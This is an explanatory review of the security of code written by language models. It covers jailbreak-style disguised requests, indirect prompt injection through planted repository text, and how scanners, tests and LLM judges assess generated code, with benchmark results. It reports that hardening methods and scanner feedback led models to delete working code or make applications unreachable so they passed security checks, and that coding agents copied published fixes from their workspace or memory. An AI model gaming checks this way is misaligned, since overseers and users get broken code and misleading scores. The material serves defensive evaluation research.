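# Security of Code Generated by Language Models under Adversarial or Obfuscated Prompts

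## What counts as insecure code, malicious code and a steering prompt?

A code model is a language model that people use to write, complete or repair computer code. Some code models finish a line while a programmer types, and others work as coding agents, with tools that let them read, change and run files over many steps. The output depends on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. Some prompts for ordinary software lead the model to write code with a security flaw. Rewording a request for harmful software can also get a model to write what its developers trained it to refuse. Both problems are called "code security", and papers on them share many models and terms, so readers can easily mistake a figure about one for a figure about the other.

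### From prompt to program

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again, until the program is complete. The probability of a whole program y, made of n tokens, is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

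The prompt x appears in every factor, so changing one word of it can slightly shift all of them, including the one at the point where the program either checks untrusted input or fails to. The procedure itself doesn't test whether the program is safe or even works, although a coding agent may run tests afterwards. The choice of token also usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce a sound program on one run and a flawed one on the next. Researchers therefore report rates over many outputs.

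Training sets a language model's probabilities, typically in the stages that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Pre-training on a large amount of internet text teaches the model to predict the next token. Supervised fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the kind of answer that people prefer. Developers use the later stages to curb harmful output, but the abilities from pre-training can remain, and NIST notes that attackers try to recover them.

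Refusal training is one such curb. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's older practice of training models to answer safe prompts in full and decline unsafe ones, based on the intent each prompt appeared to show. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one wording of a technical request but declined another that asked for exactly the same information. The paper's replacement method, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, grades the answer instead. Each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the training reward is r = h × s. A dangerous answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. The most helpful answer that stays within the rules gets the highest reward, so many of the model's replies fall between a refusal and full assistance.

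Filters are separate programs around the model. An input filter reads the request before the model answers, and an output filter reads the answer before the user sees it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and may pass a request for offensive hacking techniques to a less capable model. It has done this since launching Fable 5 in June 2026, when Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the arrangement also covered certain questions in biology and chemistry. A tester who only counts refusals would record a rerouted request as answered, though a different model wrote the answer. NIST warns that people can attack filters too, and that filters may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard.

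### A flaw or a purpose

Suppose a shop asks a language model for a web form where customers type an order number to track their parcel. The generated code pastes whatever the customer types into a database query and runs it. This works for an order number, but a visitor can type something that the database interprets as part of a command, and the database will then carry out the visitor's command along with the shop's. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* divides this error, SQL injection, into stages: the code reads the input, checks it incorrectly, inserts it into the query and sends the query to the database server, which processes it.

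The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard public catalogue of types of software flaw, and it lists the shop's mistake as CWE-89. If the form also printed the visitor's text back onto the page unchecked, that would be cross-site scripting, CWE-79. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* includes both among its examples and distinguishes a CWE number, which identifies a type of flaw, from a CVE number, which is given to a specific flaw in a specific product once it is publicly known.

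MITRE defines a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, and a vulnerability as a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that someone can exploit to do damage. If the shop's query code only received numbers that another part of the system had already verified, the weakness would still be there, but nobody could exploit it. Insecure code, then, is code with a legitimate purpose that contains at least one vulnerability. MITRE discourages the word "insecure" in the names of its entries because it doesn't identify the actual error, so a claim that some output is insecure is more useful with a CWE number.

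Malicious code is code whose purpose is to do harm. A program meant to lock a stranger's files until the owner pays is malicious however it is written. Most of the definitions that NIST collects in its glossary are also based on purpose, and one covers software "intentionally included or inserted in a system for a harmful purpose". But several require that somebody has already placed the program in a victim's system, usually covertly, and one requires that it "successfully infects a host". Those definitions exclude a harmful program that exists only in a chat window. Anyone who tests code models has to judge such programs, and so has to work from purpose.

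"Insecure" and "malicious" are separate labels, and the quality of the code doesn't determine either. The shop's form still has an innocent purpose however badly the model writes it. The file-locking program is malicious whether it is full of bugs or so well written that a security scanner finds nothing.

### The administration tool

A program's purpose is sometimes hard to tell from its code. For example, an IT department needs a program that can remotely view screens, copy files and install software to look after staff laptops. The same code is spyware when installed on someone's laptop without their knowledge. *What is Malware?*, an essay by a practitioner who fights malware, argues that whether a program is malware depends less on its capabilities than on how an attacker uses it.

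A model or filter has to assess a request before anyone uses the output, based only on the request and any available information about the person asking. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, with a different response for each. "Dual use" means useful for both good and bad ends. For its Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic defines prohibited use as activity that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. High-risk dual use includes work with real defensive applications, such as exploiting a vulnerability to show that it exists.

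Whether safeguards should stop a request also depends on who sends it. Anthropic runs a programme in which verified security professionals face fewer blocks, and since October 2026 it has had three levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes two products built on one model. Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. A benchmark that sends anonymous prompts cannot represent cases where safeguards should stop a request from one customer but allow the same request from another.

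*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) varies the stated intent while keeping the task the same. It has 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Cyber compromise is one of its seven areas of harm, and many of the tasks involve no code. A model counts as consistently safe on a set only if its answers to all three versions are safe. GPT-5.4 did better on this measure than Llama 3.1 8B, although the two had similar average safety over single prompts. Behaviour on the dual-use prompts also changed when they were paraphrased, even though the paraphrases kept the meaning and the ambiguity. The administration tool is a dual-use case too, so a single verdict on one wording is weak evidence of how a model treats the task.

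### Who is doing the steering

A steering prompt is any prompt text that changes how safe the generated code is, whether by design or by accident. The term covers three situations, which differ in who, if anyone, intends the harm.

In misuse, the user wants malicious code that the model's safeguards are meant to block, and the victim is normally someone outside the conversation. The user may send a disguised request, reworded to make its purpose harder to recognise. A bypass occurs when the model complies with a request that its safeguards should have stopped. NIST classifies this as "misuse enablement" and calls an attack by a system's own user on its output restrictions a "jailbreak".

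In a planted-text attack, the user is honest, and a third party has put instructions into something the model will read while it works, such as a file in a code repository. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a comment in a file and an order from the user both arrive as tokens. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and notes that in many cases it harms the primary user. The attack can introduce a vulnerability into the user's own software or cause outright malicious behaviour. Refusal training aimed at ill-intentioned users is of limited relevance here because the user has no ill intention to detect.

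A prompt's wording can also steer a model toward insecure code by accident, without an attacker. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports that models introduce vulnerabilities more often as everyday prompts become less clear, less complete and less consistent. Its main tests used Python, and the pattern held for matching tasks in Java and C/C++. Prompts can also steer a model toward safer code. In the same paper's tests, prompting a model to reason in steps or to correct its own work reduced the damage from poor wording. *The Language of Security* (2026) deletes one grammatical constituent at a time from prompts for security-relevant code to see which deletions change the security of the generated code.

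Real cases can mix these. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) studies poisoned repositories and also varies how the honest user words the task, because real users differ widely in how precisely, emotionally and noisily they describe coding tasks. According to the paper, earlier work either held the prompt fixed or concentrated on the attacker's wording. An agent's reaction to planted text may depend on incidental wording in its user's request.

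### Two kinds of test

Tests of coding models also differ in whether they target malicious or insecure code. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious coding prompts and complained that the literature repeatedly conflates the two kinds of test. Refusal evaluation addresses deliberate misuse by requesting malicious programs and labeling each response according to whether the model declines. Vulnerability evaluation gives the model routine programming tasks and checks the code for exploitable flaws, typically labeled with CWE entries. The threat in this case is that an honest user ends up with bad software. Young and Moody excluded several benchmarks, including CodeSecEval and SecRepoBench, because they evaluate vulnerabilities.

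A model that refuses every request for malicious code but always writes the shop's form with the injection flaw would get a perfect score on a refusal evaluation and zero on a vulnerability evaluation. The scores would be reversed for a model that always writes the form without flaws but also writes the file-locking program for anyone who asks. A model that refused everything would pass a refusal evaluation and leave no code to audit, so vulnerability evaluations have reason to report a secure-and-functional rate, the share of outputs that both do the task and pass the security checks.

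Real models need not be so lopsided, and a careful developer might well do better on both, but the training signals differ. Refusal training teaches a model to recognise bad intent, and the shop's request contains none. *SecureForge* (2026), which searches for prompts that lead models to write flawed code, found that benign prompts produced flaws more often than adversarial ones. It suggests that safety training has reduced malicious attacks but done little about unintentional harm. The comparison was a by-product of a filtering step, so it is better evidence that the two problems are separate than of why they are separate.

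Even two refusal rates may not be comparable. Young and Moody found collections of 100 to 12,662 prompts, which differed in whether the request was direct or disguised and whether it was addressed to a chatbot or an agent. In their example, a model that refuses 80% of the prompts in each of two collections has not necessarily behaved the same way on both.

### From an answer to a harm

A compliance rate is the share of malicious requests that a model does not refuse. People often read it as a measure of danger, and several things have to happen between the one and the other. For a malicious request drawn from some fixed collection, let C mean that the model complies, H that the output really is harmful, R that it runs, and A that it achieves its purpose. The probability that all four hold is

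P(C, H, R, A) = P(C) × P(H | C) × P(R | C, H) × P(A | C, H, R)

where the bar means "given that". P(R | C, H), for instance, is the share of programs that run among those that a model agreed to write and that are in fact harmful.

Every factor is at most 1, so for a single attempt the rate of working harm can't exceed the compliance rate. The other three factors determine how far below the compliance rate it falls. P(H | C) is lower when a model appears to help but returns an empty skeleton or a harmless substitute for what the user wanted. The graded answers that Yuan and colleagues train for are meant to affect both P(H | C) and P(C). However, partial help is not always safe. Uppaal and colleagues found that general, non-operational answers to dual-use prompts were often unsafe, while answers that first turned the request into a safer task rarely were.

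To run, code must first parse and then execute. In *Breaking the Code* (2025), Saha and colleagues check these two conditions separately. One automated judge looks for syntax errors without running the code. Another runs the program in a container, an isolated environment, and passes it if it finishes without errors. Passing establishes R but doesn't settle A, because a program can finish without errors and still accomplish nothing. A program can also fail because it lacks a component that a competent user could supply in a minute.

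P(H | C) from one study should not be multiplied by P(C) from another, because P(H | C) is measured only on requests that a particular model accepted, and these may be the milder ones. Wording can also move the two factors in opposite directions. Suppose a disguise raises compliance from c to c′ but muddles the request enough that the share of accepted requests producing working harmful code drops from q to q′. The disguise has made the model more dangerous only if c′q′ is greater than cq, and a study that reports only c and c′ does not provide enough information to determine this.

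The formula also describes a single attempt, and a user can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches 1 as k grows, even when p is small. Repeated attempts on one model are not fully independent, since a request that fails once may fail every time for the same reason. Still, a low single-attempt success rate is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying and can tell a working program from a broken one.

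## How is generated code checked for security flaws?

The shop's parcel-tracking form makes a good test case because its flaw fits in one line. Below are two Python versions of the function that looks up an order. In both, `order` is whatever the visitor typed.

```python
# Joined version
def track(order):
    query = "SELECT status FROM orders WHERE number = '" + order + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

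# Parameterised version
def track(order):
    query = "SELECT status FROM orders WHERE number = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (order,)).fetchall()
```

The joined version pastes the visitor's text into the query. The parameterised version sends a query with a question mark as a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately as a value. Whatever that text contains, the database only compares it with the stored order numbers. Small mistakes can undo this fix. For example, according to GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, putting quotation marks around the placeholder leaves the code open to injection again.

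### Static analysis

Static analysis examines code without running it. Bandit, a scanner for Python, parses a program into a tree of its parts and compares them with a list of risky patterns. Its rule *B608* looks for text that resembles an SQL statement and is assembled from pieces, so it matches the joined version but not the parameterised one.

Bandit gives such an alert low confidence, or medium confidence if the assembled text appears directly inside the call that executes it. The joined version above gets low confidence because it stores the query in a variable first. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, counted only Bandit alerts of medium confidence or higher. That setting is reasonable, but it would have discarded this alert. According to OpenSSF's *CWE-89*, Bandit detects a query assembled in one statement but misses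 the same query assembled over two. Bandit also raises an alert when other code has already verified the order number and nobody can exploit the weakness.

CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, follows data instead. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* describes how it models a program as a graph, in which the nodes are places that hold values and the edges show where each value can go next. To find an injection, CodeQL looks for a path from a source, where untrusted data enters, to a sink, which here is the call that runs the query. Ordinary data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same, and joining `order` to other text creates a new value. CodeQL therefore uses taint tracking, which also follows anything derived from the untrusted value. In the joined version, CodeQL reports the path from the web request through `order` and `query` to `execute`. In the parameterised version, it reports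 nothing because the visitor's text reaches `execute` only as a parameter.

This method must identify where user-controlled data enters the program, where it is executed, and every step between. In GitHub's *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user asked why CodeQL hadn't flagged a string-built SQL query that Bandit had. The maintainers answered that building a suspicious string isn't a vulnerability until user-controlled data reaches a place where the string is executed. They added that CodeQL had no model of the data library the user's code used. Library functions without available source code and behaviour determined only at run time can also prevent the analysis from following the data.

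Many tests of code models ask for a single function, and a clean CodeQL report on an isolated function is weak evidence that it is safe. For example, `track` contains no web request on its own, so CodeQL has no source of untrusted input to trace. The flaw appears only once somebody adds the page that calls `track`.

Both versions also share a flaw that neither tool is built to find. The code never checks whose order it is, so anyone who guesses a neighbour's order number can see the neighbour's parcel. Lunghi and colleagues list missing authorisation checks among the flaws that pattern-based rules cannot detect.

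### Functional tests, security tests and fuzzing

A functional test runs the code on ordinary input and checks the output. For the shop, the tester puts two orders in a small database, calls `track("1001")` and checks that it returns the status of order 1001. Both versions pass, because an ordinary order number contains no SQL.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for judging generated code by whether it passes tests. Researchers then mostly scored code by its similarity to a reference answer, which penalises correct programs that look different. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They ran the programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because generated code is often wrong and can damage the machine that runs it.

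Functional tests usually don't check for security flaws, sometimes by design. For *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) wrote tests for 91 security-sensitive tasks. One task is to write code that deletes an email address from a database. The test creates a database, runs the code and checks that the address is gone. Unsafe programs that complete the task are meant to pass, because a separate check covers security.

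A security test runs the code on hostile input, such as calling `track` with an order number that contains a quotation mark followed by a condition that is always true. No order has that number, so `track` should return an empty list. The parameterised version does, but the joined version fails the test because it returns the status of every order in the shop.

Security tests can themselves be faulty. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024) describes how annotators for the CodeSecEval benchmark wrote a secure and an insecure solution to each task, then revised until the secure one passed every test and the insecure one failed at least one security test. Another benchmark, BaxBench, starts each generated web application in a container and runs exploits against it. With either benchmark, a pass rules out only the attacks its test writers anticipated, just as the parameterised `track` passes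 the injection test but still shows visitors their neighbours' parcels.

Fuzzing replaces hand-picked inputs with many automatically generated ones, often made by randomly altering valid inputs. A fuzzer would soon feed `track` a lone quotation mark, and the joined version would stop with a database syntax error, while the parameterised version would return an empty list. Failures are harder to recognise when nothing crashes. A query that returns other customers' rows looks normal unless the tester has supplied a rule, such as that one order number may return at most one row. Fuzzing is better suited to memory errors in C, which often cause crashes. It requires code that runs, and it can miss a flaw that only a very unusual input would reach. None of the studies discussed below used fuzzing to decide which programs were secure.

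### LLM judges and human reviewers

An LLM judge is a language model that takes a task and the code another model wrote for it, and classifies whether the code contains an exploitable vulnerability. It doesn't need a running program or a rule for each type of flaw, so it could in principle detect the missing ownership check in `track`. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) added GPT-4o as a second checker because CodeQL covered only some of the 25 CWE types under study.

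*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that LLM judges sometimes changed their verdict on a program when it looked different but behaved the same. For example, padding that made a wrong program look more complex could lead a judge to call it correct. The experiment tested verdicts on correctness, so it doesn't show how often security verdicts would change in the same way.

Human review usually serves as the reference for the other checks, but its reliability depends on what reviewers are asked. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had one trained reviewer label 1,080 programs and a second independently label 108 of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Each reviewer only had to decide whether one named CWE was present, so a program marked secure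 could still contain other flaws.

Lunghi and colleagues asked more broadly whether anyone could exploit any vulnerability in a program, given its task. Two engineers with seven and eight years of experience labelled 50 programs and agreed on 33. One called 30 of the 50 secure and the other only 17. At those rates, chance would give 46.8% agreement, so κ = (0.66 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) = 0.36. An LLM judge agreed with the engineers on 74% and 72% of the programs, more often than they agreed with each other. Where the engineers agreed, the judge matched them in 84.9% of cases. The judge is therefore about as good as one of these engineers at this task, but that is a fairly low standard because the engineers often disagreed.

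### How often the checks are wrong

Most research still depends on scanners. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine papers on code generation from 2025, and eight used static analysis tools. They then compared two such tools with their own human labels, on Python code that GPT-4o had written and revised after criticising its own work. Human reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure. Semgrep, a pattern-based scanner, passed 60%, but it matched the human label on only 65% of individual programs. The totals were close because its missed flaws and false alarms, each a little under a fifth of the sample, roughly cancelled out.

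Recall is the share of flawed programs that a tool flags, and precision is the share of flagged programs that are flawed. Semgrep had a recall of 0.54 and a precision of 0.52. CodeQL had a recall of 0.34, missing about two-thirds of the flawed programs, and a precision of 0.67. Counting only programs that both tools flagged raised precision to 0.76 but lowered recall to 0.30. GPT-4o repeatedly offered a web redirect check that a crafted address could bypass, and neither tool flagged it.

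Recall also depends heavily on the benchmark's tasks. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on working programs from three models. On SecEvalPlus, a part of CodeSecEval, between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working programs failed a security test, and the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of those failures. On RiskyPy, recall was between 80.0% and 93.8%, but that benchmark includes only tasks where a scanner had flagged a model's solution.

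Even the high recall on RiskyPy was not very informative, because the scanners flagged secure programs nearly as often as insecure ones. Precision was 47.6% to 61.2%, while 45.5% to 58.0% of all working programs were insecure. An LLM judge supplied the reference labels, so these figures include its errors. BaxBench used live exploits instead. For the strongest of the three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, 38.6% of flagged applications were exploitable, compared with 41.0% of all working ones, so an alert did not help predict whether an attack would succeed.

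LLM judges can fail in the other direction. For a study of methods that are meant to make generated code safer, Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, checked a random sample of programs by hand. The 2025 version of *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* gives these counts for three scanners and two LLM judges:

| Checker | Flawed, flagged | Flawed, missed | Sound, flagged | Sound, passed |
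|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 19 | 0 | 21 |
| Bearer | 9 | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Bandit | 3 | 18 | 2 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 21 | 0 | 21 | 0 |

Llama flagged every program, so its perfect recall is uninformative. Qwen was hardly better, and it once reported that sensitive data was leaking through a log in a program that kept no log. The sample is small (the paper reports 44 programs, though each row adds up to 42), and both judges are older models that were given no examples. GPT-5.1, the newer judge that Lunghi and colleagues used, did far better against human labels. Each LLM judge therefore needs to be validated on the kind of code it will label.

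*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) found that CodeQL and SonarQube raised proportionally fewer false alarms than language models did, but it tested them on software projects that weren't specifically machine-written. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), CodeQL and a commercial scanner, Snyk Code, reported different flaws in the same C and C++ code from ten models. Some of the files in that study contained no generated code.

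### When broken code counts as secure

An empty file passes every check for security flaws because it contains no vulnerable code. If a model answers the shop's request with a blank function, Bandit has no pattern to match, CodeQL has no path to follow, and the hostile order number retrieves nothing. Fu and colleagues show a real case in which a model trained to write secure code answered a request for a network tool with only comments.

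Earlier work usually measured security by dividing the number of secure programs by the number of distinct programs that compiled. This metric can count a program as secure even if it doesn't do its job, and removing duplicates distorts the rate further. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, the metric gives 50%, although only one in ten of the model's outputs is secure.

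For function alone, the standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k outputs works. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n outputs for a task, counting the c outputs that pass the functional tests, and calculating

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k outputs picked at random are all failures. Benchmarks average the result over their tasks. Fu and colleagues' secure-pass@k uses the same formula, but c counts only the outputs that pass both the functional tests and the security check.

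Suppose a model answers the shop's request ten times. Eight outputs work, and three of those are also secure. With k = 1:

- pass@1 = 1 − C(2, 1) / C(10, 1) = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8
- secure-pass@1 = 1 − C(7, 1) / C(10, 1) = 1 − 7/10 = 0.3

If the two broken outputs are blank, a check for flaws alone would count five of the ten as secure, a rate of 0.5. Whether programs work and whether they are secure have to be checked on the same outputs. If 80% of programs work on one benchmark and 50% are secure on another, there is no way to tell how many are both. Even if both rates came from a single benchmark, anywhere from 30% to 50% of the programs could be both.

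Secure-pass@k also depends on k. For the same ten outputs, secure-pass@5 is 1 − C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. This higher figure is only relevant to a user who can recognise a secure, functional output among the five. For a user who accepts the first answer, the secure-and-functional rate is secure-pass@1.

Fu and colleagues applied both measures to SVEN, a method that fine-tunes a model to favour secure code. SVEN raised the share of secure programs by 18.26 points, to 71.91%, under the older metric. It raised secure-pass@1 by 3.07 points, to 29.14%.

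Dai and colleagues asked whether this was a wider problem. They tested SVEN and three other methods: SafeCoder, which also fine-tunes the model; CodeGuard+, which changes how the model picks tokens; and PromSec, which rewrites the prompt using a scanner's feedback. They applied the methods to up to seven models, using two sets of 1,140 and 1,201 Python tasks. A program counted as secure only if CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit all passed it. Pass rates varied widely between scanners. For one model with SafeCoder, CodeQL passed 98.8% of programs, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%.

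Most of the methods did not raise secure-pass@1, the share of programs that are both secure and functional, and several lowered it. With PromSec, the share of GPT-3.5-Turbo's programs that passed Bandit's checks rose from 75.4% to 84.7%, but the share that passed every functional test fell from 50.8% to 31.7%, and secure-pass@1 fell from 32.2% to 24.5%. CodeGuard+ raised secure-pass@1 for two models, but the experimenters had told it which types of flaw to avoid.

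Dai and colleagues read DeepSeek-Coder programs that had gone from insecure but working to "secure" but broken. PromSec accounted for 63 of these. In 92% of them it had removed the vulnerable code, and the other 8% of programs were unrelated to the task. SVEN accounted for 69, and had removed code in 75% of them and produced gibberish, such as one word repeated, in 9%. The methods also broke programs that needed no repair. Across the larger and smaller models, an average of 42% of the programs that had been both secure and working on the 1,140-task set stopped working.

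These results have limits. Dai and colleagues chose small or old models to match the original papers, and a language model wrote the functional tests for the larger task set. Scanner errors also affect secure-pass@1. The paper proposes another score, SAFE, which gives partial credit because a program that fails a single test may need only a small correction. SAFE is zero if any scanner flags the program and (eᵖ − 1) / (e − 1) otherwise, where p is the share of functional tests passed. An unflagged program that passes half the tests scores about 0.38. Most of the methods did poorly on the larger functional benchmark under SAFE as well.

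Code from newer models can still appear more secure because it doesn't work. Lunghi and colleagues had a scanner interrupt models as they wrote and show them its alerts. BaxBench requires each application to accept outside connections, but a Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions told them to prioritize the task. Neither the exploits nor legitimate users could then reach the application. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of applications that the exploits broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that were both secure and functional also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%.

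Broken code can also mislead an LLM judge. When Lunghi and colleagues applied PromSec to Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on RiskyPy, the share of programs judged secure rose from 47.9% to 68.5%, but the share that worked fell from 72.6% to 1.4%.

Scanner feedback helped in some settings. On RiskyPy, the interruptions raised DeepSeek's secure-and-functional rate from 52.5% to 64.4%. However, scanner alerts are a poor measure of whether scanner feedback improved security. Across the methods that used a scanner on RiskyPy, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but only two showed a significant gain when assessed by the independent judge.

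## How often is the code unsafe when nobody is attacking?

To measure the effect of a steering prompt, a researcher needs to compare the flaw rate with the steering text to the rate with an ordinary request, using the same tasks, model and checker. If 50% of programs contain a flaw with the steering text and 45% contain one without it, the text accounts for only five percentage points of the 50%.

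Early studies found high rates of unsafe code even without an attacker. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues at New York University tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs it wrote. In 2022, Perry and colleagues at Stanford studied people who use such tools. Developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure, according to The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026). That confidence makes any rate of flaws more serious, because people are less likely to check code they trust.

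### One function at a time

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has run the same test repeatedly since July 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, covering four types of flaw, with five tasks for each combination of language and flaw. The model receives a comment describing a function and has to complete the function. Both a secure version and an insecure version would fit the description, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode then runs its own scanner on the result.

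Two of the flaw types, SQL injection and cross-site scripting, could occur in the shop's parcel form. Weak cryptography means using encryption that attackers can break. Log injection means writing a user's text to a log file unfiltered. If the shop logs every order number, a visitor could type a line break followed by a fake entry, and whoever reads the log might believe it.

The table gives the share of outputs that passed the scan in 2026. The July and October figures by flaw type come from Vonk (2026), *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*.

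| | Spring | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Mean of the four rows | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Average that Veracode reports | 55% | 56% | 62% |

The average of 56% is not close to the result for any of these flaw types. The models usually chose a sound encryption method but rarely filtered log entries. If the tests had covered only the first two flaw types, the July pass rate would have been about 85%. With only the other two, it would have been about 14%.

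According to Veracode, a model can avoid SQL injection by recognising a familiar pattern, but it has to follow data through a program to avoid the other two injection flaws. This explanation is plausible for a large application but less convincing for a test in which the model completes one function. Vonk points out that cross-site scripting also has a standard fix, which modern web frameworks apply by default, and suggests that models learn it from recent code.

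Java had the lowest pass rate of the four languages, at 29% in spring, when the others were between 57% and 62%. Veracode suspects this is because models learned from Java code that predates modern security practice.

In the July release of Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68% and Qwen3.7-max lowest at 50%. Nearly all the code was syntactically valid. Models built for coding did no better than general ones, and model size made little difference. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the rest.

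In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain in its series, to an average score of 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score, 73%. The company gave the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, so the best score has risen by one point since then.

The average is also hard to interpret. Veracode tested 11 new models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from newer, stronger models joining the list. Vonk noticed that October's results by flaw type average only 50.4%. In the design Veracode published in spring, every flaw type has the same number of tasks, so that average should equal the overall one. Instead it is nearly 12 points lower, a gap about twice the announced gain. July's figures are also inconsistent, because coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, and no mixture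 of the two can average 56%. The overall averages and the breakdowns may cover different sets of models. The results by flaw type, which barely changed, are the more useful baseline.

### When the code also has to work

Veracode's pass rate doesn't depend on whether the function works. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, measured both security and function on 200 tasks with two Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the tasks came from two published benchmarks. CyberSecEval asks for short pieces of code, and SusVibes places the model in real open-source projects with a history of vulnerabilities.

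The models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. Those answers could still contain other flaws, so the share that was fully secure may be lower. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, a page by the security firm that paid for the study, describes the same 24% to 36% as a share of the working code. On that reading, the share of all answers would be about 20% to 34%, which is only slightly lower.

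Kabanov could compare generations of models because researchers had run CyberSecEval on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. Older models produced working code only 44% to 61% of the time. Newer models did so more often, but security improved much less, and in one test the model with the most correct code ranked last for security.

Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause, because models can write more secure code than they do by default. In several cases that Kabanov audited, a model's planning notes included the right defence, but the code it wrote was still vulnerable. A general instruction to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 points on the SusVibes tasks. Requiring a threat model (an analysis of likely attacks) first raised the secure-and-functional rate to 43–49%. A separate security review afterwards brought it to 47–56%, and the extra steps took four to five times as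 much computing.

### Coding agents

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks for coding agents, drawn from 100 code repositories and covering 79 CWE types. In each task, the agent reads a feature request, explores the project and writes the code. The requests are meant to contain no security guidance, although the example on the team's slides asks for a "secure" method. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-Agent framework, solved 11.8% of the tasks both correctly and securely. Of the agent solutions that passed the functional tests, 79.3% were insecure.

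Endor Labs, a software security company, runs newer agents on these tasks and publishes a ranking. Each agent gets one attempt per task, according to Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* In June 2026, the best combination was GPT-5.5 in the code editor Cursor. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that 84.9% of that pair's solutions worked and 24.0% were secure. Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor produced working solutions at the same rate, but only 11.2% of its solutions were secure.

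The software around the model also affects the results. In OpenAI's Codex, 62.6% of GPT-5.5's solutions worked and 22.4% were secure. In Cursor, far more worked but only slightly more were secure. Claude Opus 4.8's functional rates in Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code were within two points of each other, but its secure rate was 20.7% in Cursor and 14.5% in Claude Code.

These are corrected scores. Claude Opus 4.8 initially seemed to set a record, with 24.7% in Cursor and 23.5% in Claude Code. Compagna's team then read individual solutions and found that agents had sometimes recovered the project's published fix instead of devising their own. In one case, an agent found a repaired copy of the library elsewhere in its workspace and copied it character for character. More often, in 137 of the 182 confirmed cases, the model seemed to remember the fix from training. Some of these solutions reproduced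 long comments word for word, and others included CVE numbers that the task had never mentioned.

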